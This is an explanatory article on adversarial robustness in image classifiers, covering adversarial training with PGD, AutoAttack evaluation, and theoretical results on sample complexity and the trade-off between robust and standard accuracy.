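# Adversarial Robustness and Generalization: Why Robust Accuracy and Standard Accuracy Affect Each Other

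## What robust and standard generalization are, and the argument that links them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Classifiers that do very well on pictures outside their training data can still fail on pictures that someone has altered by an amount too small to see. In the best-known case, GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the network labelled it "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still illustrates the attack with the same picture.

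The attack changed each pixel value of the panda image in whichever direction raised the network's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes add up. Suppose the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$, so it can be large for a photograph, which has many inputs. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

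An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The limit is the *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$.

### Two kinds of error

Standard generalization means performing well on unmodified examples from outside the training set. Robust generalization means still performing well when an adversary modifies those examples with the same kind of attack used in training. Some papers also use "robust generalization" for resistance to kinds of change absent from training. We call that separate property "transfer to unseen perturbations."

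Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the two goals as two expected losses, or risks. For a model $f$, examples $x$ with labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a loss $L$, they are

$$R_{\text{std}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

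The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary picks the worst change $\delta$ for each example separately. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two risks are standard error and robust error. Subtracting these errors from 100% gives standard accuracy (also called "clean" or "natural" accuracy) and robust accuracy.

The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains every change the adversary may make, usually $\Delta=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. For example, a small colour image with 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon=8/255$ lets the adversary change all 3,072 numbers at once by about 3% of the range. An $\ell_2$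 budget of 0.5 allows only about 0.9% each if the adversary spreads the change evenly, but it also allows a large change to a handful of pixels. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the norm and budget are reported with it.

Most of the evidence comes from a few datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. The usual benchmark version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

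### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training set small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversary inside that problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training, which in practice uses the training set in place of $\mathcal{D}$. *Adversarial training* alternates between the two by attacking each batch of images and then updating the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions.

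The usual inner attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it works as follows.

1. Add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel value.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Clip the result, so that no pixel value ends up more than $\epsilon$ from where it began or outside the valid range.
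5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) writes steps 3 and 4 together as $\delta^{(t+1)}=\max(\min(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\nabla_x L,\,\epsilon),-\epsilon)$. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used $\epsilon=8$ on the 0–255 pixel scale and seven steps of size 2. In seven steps, a pixel value that starts at one edge of its allowed interval can move 14 units, which is most of the way to the other edge. Each step needs its own gradient, which adds computing time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training iteration with ten PGD steps at nine times that of a regular one.

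PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found many separate maxima with very similar loss values, which suggests that one run is usually about as good as another. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for improving the weights. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the training loss still fell steadily. Their adversarially trained wide residual network, a common design for image recognition, reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training.

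### Why testing needs a stronger attack

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right under *every* allowed change, and nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead report accuracy under some attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

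The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers. If a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes exactly zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Such a network appears robust only because of rounding, since dividing its raw outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of its decisions.

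Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are versions of PGD that automatically reduce their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. AutoAttack requires no manual tuning, which makes results from different groups comparable. When Croce and Hein reran the evaluations of more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

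RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to submitted models at fixed budgets of $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 and $\ell_2$ 0.5 on the CIFAR datasets and $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 on ImageNet. It excludes models that have zero gradients, random components, or an optimization loop at prediction time, because these features tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much real robustness. It also accepts results from outside attacks and lists them where they beat AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench across four combinations of dataset and budget.

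### Standard error plus boundary error

Robust error can never be lower than standard error. Making no change at all is one of the adversary's options, so an image that a model already gets wrong counts as wrong under attack too. The remaining robust errors are images that the model gets right until the adversary moves them. These lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer switches from one class to another. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call their share the *boundary error* and write the exact split

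$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f),$$

where $R_{\text{nat}}$ is standard error.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255. Its 24.7% robust error consists of 6.4 points of standard error and 18.3 points of boundary error. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has 12.7 points of standard error and 41.5 points of boundary error, measured with the weaker PGD attack. Both errors are roughly half as large in the newer model, and boundary error still makes up about three quarters of the total.

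### The argument from generalization

Robust test error also splits in another way, by asking how much of it is already present on the training set. The argument that robustness is largely a problem of generalization rests on this split, and it is short:

1. Robust test error equals robust training error plus the robust generalization gap.
2. Networks can often drive robust training error close to zero.
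3. What remains is then almost all gap. It is a failure to generalize, and its size depends on the data, the model and the training settings.

The equation holds by definition. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the gap for an attack $\mathcal{A}$ as $\text{RobAcc}^{\mathcal{A}}_{\text{train}}-\text{RobAcc}^{\mathcal{A}}_{\text{test}}$, which is the same statement in terms of accuracy. In practice, the paper measures the gap with ten-step PGD and uses AutoAttack only for test accuracy. A training error "near zero" usually means near zero under PGD, which takes less compute than AutoAttack.

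The claim about training error is empirical, and Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made it prominent with a result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. It fitted the training set fully even under attack, but its robust test accuracy was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images. Its accuracy on unmodified test images was about 87%. The gap between robust training and test error therefore accounts for nearly all of the 53 points of robust test error. Under the split of Zhang and colleagues, the same 53 points consist of about 13 points of standard error and 40 of boundary error. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, the gap was small and robust accuracy was around 90%.

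In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024), training errors on CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet also fell to zero while the robust gap kept growing, and larger budgets gave larger gaps. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists low robust training error with high robust test error as a persistent challenge. Rice and colleagues documented *robust overfitting*, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training, so fitting the training set completely is often undesirable.

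The premise about training error matters because a network that fits the attacked training images has enough capacity for that task, so the problem must lie in how it generalizes to new images. If it could not fit them, the likely causes would be too small a network or a poor optimizer. Mądry and colleagues saw this failure in small networks, which ended up predicting the same class for every input when trained against PGD. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) argue against another explanation, that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on these tasks, by noting that people usually manage both. They also construct a setting where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data.

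The premise that robust training error is near zero is the one most likely to fail on large datasets. A big network can memorize fifty thousand images and their attacked versions if it trains on them for a hundred or more passes. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used up to 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. Robust overfitting disappeared, but robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 300 million generated images, and in the runs behind their scaling laws the network saw each image about once, so memorization can hardly play a part. Robust training error presumably stays well above zero in those runs, and much of the remaining test error would then come from training error, which the simple argument leaves out.

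Some of that error may come from the attacked images rather than the model. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% no matter how much one scales up. In a small study, they found that people also do no better than about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label.

### Claims that are easy to confuse

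The argument above claims that robustness requires generalization. A robust model must be correct on new examples under attack, so it must also do well on the unmodified versions, because robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy on the same test set.

The reverse claim, that good standard generalization requires robustness, is false in general. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, an ordinarily trained MNIST network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible if adversarial examples make up only a tiny share of the data distribution. A test set of ordinary images would then almost never include one.

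Whether robustness improves standard generalization seems to depend on the setting. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the standard test error of an MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84%. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank with more data, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered standard accuracy. This loss is called the *accuracy-robustness trade-off*, and researchers disagree about whether it is avoidable.

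The evidence on these claims comes from theorems, controlled training experiments, comparisons of released models and, more recently, language models. The sections below follow that order, starting with proofs about how much training data it can take to make a model robust.

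## Proofs that robust accuracy can need more training data

Schmidt and colleagues reached 47% robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best published at the time but still about 50 points below the training accuracy. They suspected that 50,000 images, enough for good standard accuracy, might be too few for robust accuracy. Training more networks can't settle this, because a better training method might always turn up. They therefore constructed data with an exactly known distribution and proved how many examples any method would need, a number called the *sample complexity* of the task.

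### Two Gaussian classes

In their main model, each example is a list of $d$ numbers. A fair coin picks the label $y=\pm1$, and the example is then

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma g,$$

where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know, $g$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. The two classes are round clouds centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The length of $\theta^*$ is about $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate carries a class signal of about 1. The noise may be much larger than that, up to a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

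A single coordinate then barely helps tell the classes apart, but many coordinates together separate them very well. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one training example $(x,y)$ is enough for a standard classification error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner uses $w=yx$ as its weights and labels a new input $x'$ by the sign of $\langle w,x'\rangle$, the weighted sum of its coordinates.

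Robust error needs more. Against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a constant budget $\epsilon$ of at most 1/4, the number of examples needed for 1% robust error lies between

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\quad\text{and}\quad c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$, when the noise is at the top of its allowed range. For tiny budgets, below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is still enough.

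### Where the square root comes from

The upper bound uses a very simple learner, which averages its $n$ training examples after multiplying each by its label. The signal is the same in every example and the noise is independent, so the average is

$$w=\theta^*+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,h,$$

with $h$ again standard Gaussian noise. A hundred examples cut the noise in the weights by a factor of ten.

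The classifier labels a new example correctly if the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive. The margin has mean about $d$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2\approx\sigma\sqrt d\,\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$. With one training example, the standard deviation is roughly $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, which stays well below $d$ as long as $\sigma$ is a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$. This is why the model limits the noise to that order.

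The adversary moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, and so lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. (This is the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the panda attack.) If the entries of $\theta^*$ are themselves draws from a standard Gaussian, as in the lower-bound proof, each weight is Gaussian with variance $1+\sigma^2/n$. The average absolute value of a Gaussian is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the adversary gains

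$$\epsilon\|w\|_1\approx 0.8\,\epsilon\,d\,\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}.$$

The classifier resists the attack on most examples once the most the attack can reduce the margin falls below the average margin $d$. For small $\epsilon$, this takes about $n=0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$ training examples, which is of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$.

The same noise in the weights therefore does far more harm under attack. On an ordinary input, the contributions of the wrong weights mostly cancel out, but an adversary chooses a perturbation that hurts the classifier through every weight, whether that weight reflects signal or noise.

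For $d=10^8$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, $\sqrt d$ is 10,000, $d^{1/4}$ is 100, and $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is 625. The true requirement is 625 times a constant that depends on the noise. At $\sigma=65$, about the most noise that still allows 1% standard error from one example, the formulas above give the following.

| Training examples | Adversary's gain, relative to the average margin | Standard error | Robust error |
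|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.9% | about 100% |
| 100 | 1.3 | about 0 | about 100% |
| 175 | 1.0 | about 0 | about 50% |
| 200 | 0.94 | about 0 | about 2% |
| 400 | 0.68 | about 0 | about 0 |

As the training set grows from 1 to 100 examples, the classifier becomes essentially perfect on ordinary inputs while its robust accuracy stays near zero. Then robust accuracy jumps within a few dozen examples. The jump is sharp because the model has so many independent coordinates that all the examples have nearly the same margin.

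The constants in the theorem itself are much looser. Schmidt and colleagues guarantee 1% robust error from $64\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, or 40,000 here, provided that $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$, or about 3.1. But with so little noise, the adversary's gain against a one-example classifier is at most about 0.8 of the average margin, so one example would already be enough. The theorem is therefore much more useful for showing how the requirement grows with $d$ than for estimating the number of examples needed at any particular $d$.

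### Why no other algorithm escapes

Averaging is a crude method, and one might hope that a neural network would need fewer examples. The lower bound rules this out, up to the logarithm, for every algorithm and any amount of computing power. The proof never looks inside the algorithm. It works with what the training examples reveal about $\theta^*$:

1. Draw $\theta^*$ at random from a standard Gaussian. After $n$ examples, the best available knowledge of $\theta^*$ is another Gaussian, centred on a shrunken version of the training average. Call this centre $\mu'$.
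2. Given the training set, a new positive example is then Gaussian with mean $\mu'$. A new negative example has mean $-\mu'$ and the same spread.
3. The adversary subtracts $\mu'$ from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. Both classes now have exactly the same distribution, centred on zero.
4. No classifier can separate two identical distributions, so its robust error is at least one half.

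Step 3 is within the budget only if no coordinate of $\mu'$ exceeds $\epsilon$. With few examples, the shrinkage is strong and every coordinate of $\mu'$ is small, so the attack stays within the budget. With more examples, $\mu'$ grows towards $\theta^*$, and the adversary can no longer cancel it. The $\log d$ comes from this condition, because $\epsilon$ must be at least as large as the largest of $d$ random coordinates, not just a typical one.

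The bound cannot be higher than one half, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong on half the examples and no attack can change its output. The 100% error in the table is therefore higher than any such bound could be.

The logarithm can be large in practice. For $d=10^8$, $\epsilon=0.25$ and $\sigma=65$, the bound in the proof shows that no algorithm can reach good robust accuracy with up to about seven examples, while averaging needs about 200. The theorem leaves open whether a better algorithm could succeed with, say, 50.

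The adversary in this proof doesn't need to know the classifier. For each class, it computes one fixed vector from the training data and adds it to every input in that class. The same vector works against every learning method. Researchers had already seen that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, and the Gaussian model has this property too. The same argument covers a milder threat, in which the class means shift by up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate between training and testing but nobody tampers with individual inputs.

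### Binary data and a thresholding step

The robust generalization gap on MNIST is small, which seems to contradict these results. Schmidt and colleagues explain the difference with a second model, the *Bernoulli model*. Because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, every coordinate in this model is $+1$ or $-1$. Each coordinate matches the class pattern $y\theta^*$ with probability $1/2+\tau$ and is flipped otherwise, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. With $d=10^8$, one example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% standard error, as in the Gaussian case, even if coordinates match just over 51% of the time.

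Linear classifiers are also at a disadvantage here, because each coordinate contributes only about $2\tau$ to the score of even the best one, and the adversary can remove $\epsilon$ from each. When $\epsilon$ is on the scale of $\tau$, they need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. When $\epsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, no matter how much data it is trained on.

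A nonlinear classifier can avoid the problem by replacing each coordinate with its sign before applying the weights. An adversary with a budget below 1 can move a coordinate from $+1$ to 0.1, for example, but can't change its sign, so this step restores the original input exactly. The one-example classifier then has a robust error of at most 1% for every $\epsilon<1$.

The Gaussian and Bernoulli models are about equally hard for standard learning. Robust learning needs about $\sqrt d$ times as much data in the Gaussian model as in the Bernoulli model, but only if the Bernoulli learner uses the right kind of classifier. In the Gaussian model, no choice of classifier removes the need for extra data.

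### Subsampling real datasets

To see whether real images behave similarly, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images. Each subset was balanced across classes and contained all the smaller ones. They trained with several budgets, including zero, and varied the network size. For each subset and test budget, they reported the best accuracy any network achieved, to measure the difficulty of the data rather than that of one particular network.

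On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more training images than reaching the same accuracy without one. SVHN is the most useful case because it is big enough for the curves to flatten, and standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, the data ran out before the curves flattened. This fits the suspicion that the dataset is too small but doesn't show how many images would be enough.

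These tests used 20-step PGD as the attack. A stronger attack would lower the robust accuracies, so reaching any given robust accuracy would probably take more training images.

They also tested thresholding by replacing the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed channels, one that outputs zero for pixels close to black and one that outputs zero for pixels close to white. Networks with this layer needed far fewer training images for good robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, the layer gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, even without adversarial training. The original network could have learned these filters, so fixing them reduced its capacity. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference, as the theory predicts. However, PGD gets no gradient through a channel that is stuck at zero, so a gradient-free attack might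 have reduced the gain on MNIST.

### When more data widens the difference

Schmidt's theorem covers how much data robust accuracy needs, but not how extra data affects the *standard* accuracy of a robust model. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that more data does not always help a robust model catch up with an ordinary one in standard accuracy. Whether it does depends on how the perturbation budget compares with the distance between the classes.

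They also used two Gaussian classes, with a class signal of $\mu$ in each coordinate. The loss is $-y\langle w,x\rangle$, and each weight is limited to a fixed range, here $-1$ to $1$. For each coordinate, let $u$ be the label-weighted average over the training set. Ordinary training sets the weight to the sign of $u$. Adversarial training maximizes $uw-\epsilon|w|$, where $\epsilon$ is the most the adversary can change each coordinate. This gives the same weight if $|u|$ exceeds $\epsilon$ and zero otherwise, so the robust model drops every feature whose signal in the training set is smaller than the adversary's perturbation.

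Suppose first that $\epsilon<\mu$. With very few examples, $u$ is mostly noise, so the ordinary model gains little from the features that the robust model drops. With somewhat more data, $u$ usually has the right sign but is often still below $\epsilon$, and the difference between the two models grows. With enough data, $u$ is close to $\mu$, the robust model keeps the feature, and the difference shrinks to zero. The closer $\epsilon$ is to $\mu$, the more data it takes before the difference starts to shrink. For $\mu=1$ and noise of 2, the formula of Chen and colleagues shows the difference growing up to at least 18 examples at $\epsilon=0.9$ and 36 at $\epsilon=0.99$.

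If $\epsilon>\mu$, more data only makes the robust model drop the feature more reliably, and the difference grows with every example.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) shows that more data can make the robust model worse in absolute terms on unmodified inputs. When $\epsilon\ge\mu$, the robust model's standard loss may fall briefly at first, but then it rises with every further example. The paper also reports a middle regime, for budgets slightly below $\mu$, where the loss falls, rises and falls again. This part of the theorem is wrong because the paper gives a dropped feature a weight with the wrong sign instead of zero. With a weight of zero, the middle regime disappears and the loss falls steadily for every $\epsilon<\mu$. The comparison by Chen and colleagues contains the same error, which doubles the difference but doesn't change when it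 grows or shrinks.

Their simulations with actual classification error, which don't depend on that formula, show a similar pattern. In one dimension, with signal and noise both equal to 1, the error fell with more data for budgets up to 0.5 and rose for budgets above 1. For budgets between 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell. In a two-dimensional support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, more data was already harmful at a budget of 0.7, below the signal of 1.

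Min and colleagues also proved that more training data can increase a robustly trained classifier's classification error, using a toy model that shows how artificial such cases can be. The inputs are points in columns, with positive examples at height $\mu$ and negative ones at height $-\mu$, and the classifier chooses a boundary height for each column. Where several boundaries fit equally well, it takes the one closest to zero, which happens to give a perfect classifier before any training. If the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ exceeds $2\mu$, protecting a positive example requires moving the boundary below the negative example in the same column, so the classifier gets that negative example wrong. Every newly seen column therefore adds error, and the expected error rises with each training example. But a budget this large lets the adversary move a point past the position of the opposite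 class, so no classifier could be robust on both classes.

The proofs that more data hurts apply to adversaries strong enough to erase the difference between classes, whereas people still recognize about 90% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. This is the main reason not to read these results as a warning against collecting more images. The results may still matter for individual features. Chen and colleagues allow the signal to differ between coordinates, and with unlimited data the remaining gap between the robust and ordinary models comes only from coordinates whose signal is no larger than $\epsilon$. An image could well contain clear shapes that survive the attack and faint textures that don't. Extra data would then help the robust model with the shapes, but would never give it what the ordinary model gains from the textures.

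### From chosen distributions to images

Schmidt's result is a counterexample, built on one invented distribution, to the assumption that a training set large enough for standard accuracy is always large enough for robust accuracy. It also shows that adversarial examples need not come from a defect of neural networks, since in the Gaussian model every learning method produces a vulnerable classifier when there is too little training data.

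The proof doesn't establish how many images CIFAR-10 would need for robust accuracy. A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$ numbers, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55, and at $\epsilon=0.25$, $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is only about 3.5. This comparison is rough, because $\epsilon$ in the model is relative to a class signal of about 1 per coordinate, and photographs have no single matching scale. Still, the model on its own doesn't seem to account for a gap of 50 points. The proof also starts from a task that can be solved with one example, so it doesn't imply that a task needing 50,000 images for standard accuracy would need $\sqrt d$ times as many for robust accuracy.

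In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) derive more general sample-complexity guarantees, which cover a broad class of data distributions and all possible classifiers rather than a particular kind of network. These guarantees concern how much data is sufficient, but proving that real images need more data for robustness would require a lower bound, like the one for the Gaussian model.

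Schmidt and colleagues point out that prior knowledge could get around the lower bound. The bound averages over all the values that $\theta^*$ might take, so it applies to a learner that starts with no idea where the classes are. A learner that does well on the patterns found in photographs, and badly on most others, could need less data. Such knowledge could come from the architecture, or from unlabeled or generated images. For example, the thresholding layer builds in the assumption that pixels are close to black or white. It reduced the data needed on MNIST, where this is true, but not on CIFAR-10, where it isn't.

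## Proofs and counterarguments on whether robustness must cost standard accuracy

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a learner with enough examples becomes both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task where more data would not help, because no classifier can have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy, even one built with full knowledge of the data distribution. They offered the task as a possible explanation for why image classifiers lose standard accuracy in adversarial training. Other groups accept the proof but doubt that it explains the loss on images, and they disagree about the real cause.

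### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

The first feature predicts the label fairly reliably. Each of the others is almost useless alone, because $\eta$ is small compared with the noise, but their average can be very informative. The adversary may change every feature by up to $\epsilon=2\eta$. This change is too small to flip the sign of $x_1$, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$.

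With $d=900$ and $\eta=0.1$, a classifier that outputs the sign of the average of the 900 weak features is right about 99.9% of the time, because the average has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{900}\approx0.033$, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. An adversary with $\epsilon=0.2$ can change each feature by only a fifth of its standard deviation, but this is enough to shift the mean to $-0.1y$, three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%.

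A classifier that looks only at $x_1$ has accuracy $p$ with or without the adversary. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits how far any classifier can combine the strengths of these two. If its standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against an adversary with $\epsilon\ge2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier with 95% standard accuracy can also have 95% robust accuracy, and the classifier that uses only $x_1$ achieves this.

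The proof compares two kinds of input that have exactly the same distribution. The first kind has label $+1$ and $x_1=+1$, but the adversary has made its weak features look like those of class $-1$. The second kind is unmodified and has label $-1$, but its first feature happens to be wrong, so it also has $x_1=+1$. The classifier predicts $+1$ equally often on both kinds, so its accuracy on one equals its error rate on the other.

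Let $e_a$ be the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs whose first feature agrees with the label, and $e_d$ its error rate on those whose first feature disagrees. Its standard error is $p\,e_a+(1-p)\,e_d$, and its accuracy under this attack is $(1-p)\,e_a+p\,e_d$. For a fixed standard error $\delta$, this accuracy is largest when all the errors fall on the inputs that disagree. Then $e_d=\delta/(1-p)$, which gives the bound. To resist the attack, a classifier has to rely on $x_1$ even when the other 900 features indicate the opposite label, so it misclassifies the 5% of unmodified inputs where $x_1$ disagrees with the label.

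More training data can't remove this tradeoff, because the proof doesn't depend on a training set. Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed a linear support vector machine trained in this setting with unlimited data. When the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$), ordinary training gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight and reaches standard and robust accuracy of $p$.

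Tsipras and colleagues found a similar loss in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a small residual network had 92.2% standard accuracy after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Leaving half of each batch unmodified raised standard accuracy at 8/255 to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. On small training sets, adversarial training raised standard accuracy instead. The researchers compare this effect to data augmentation, in which altered copies of the training images make up for a shortage of real ones.

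### Whether the attack changes the correct answer

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the adversary in this task changes the true label. They count a perturbed input as an adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable under the data distribution. In the example with 900 weak features, a typical attacked input with a correct $x_1$ fails this test. The first feature gives odds of 19 to 1 for the original label, but the weak features bring the combined odds to more than three million to one against it. A classifier that follows those odds makes a mistake under the theorem's definition.

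Whether it is a mistake depends on where labels come from. A spammer who rewrites a message until it looks like normal mail has still sent spam, so a filter that labels the message by what such messages usually are gets it wrong. People label photographs by looking at them, so a perturbation that nobody can see doesn't change the label. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that another definition of adversarial examples could lead to a different conclusion.

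The size of $p$ matters at least as much. At $p=0.999$ the factor in the theorem is 999, so the bound no longer restricts a classifier with 99% standard accuracy, and $x_1$ alone gives 99.9% standard and robust accuracy. The conflict therefore requires robust features that are wrong fairly often. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be true of images, since some models beat people on benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle patterns that people ignore. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people label only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, so some of the conflict at that perturbation size may be real. If people could label attacked images almost perfectly, the theorem would have little relevance to images.

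### Classes that are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured whether images from different classes are close enough for robustness and standard accuracy to conflict. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the $\ell_\infty$ distance. They excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and in Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into broad classes such as dog and bird.

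| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

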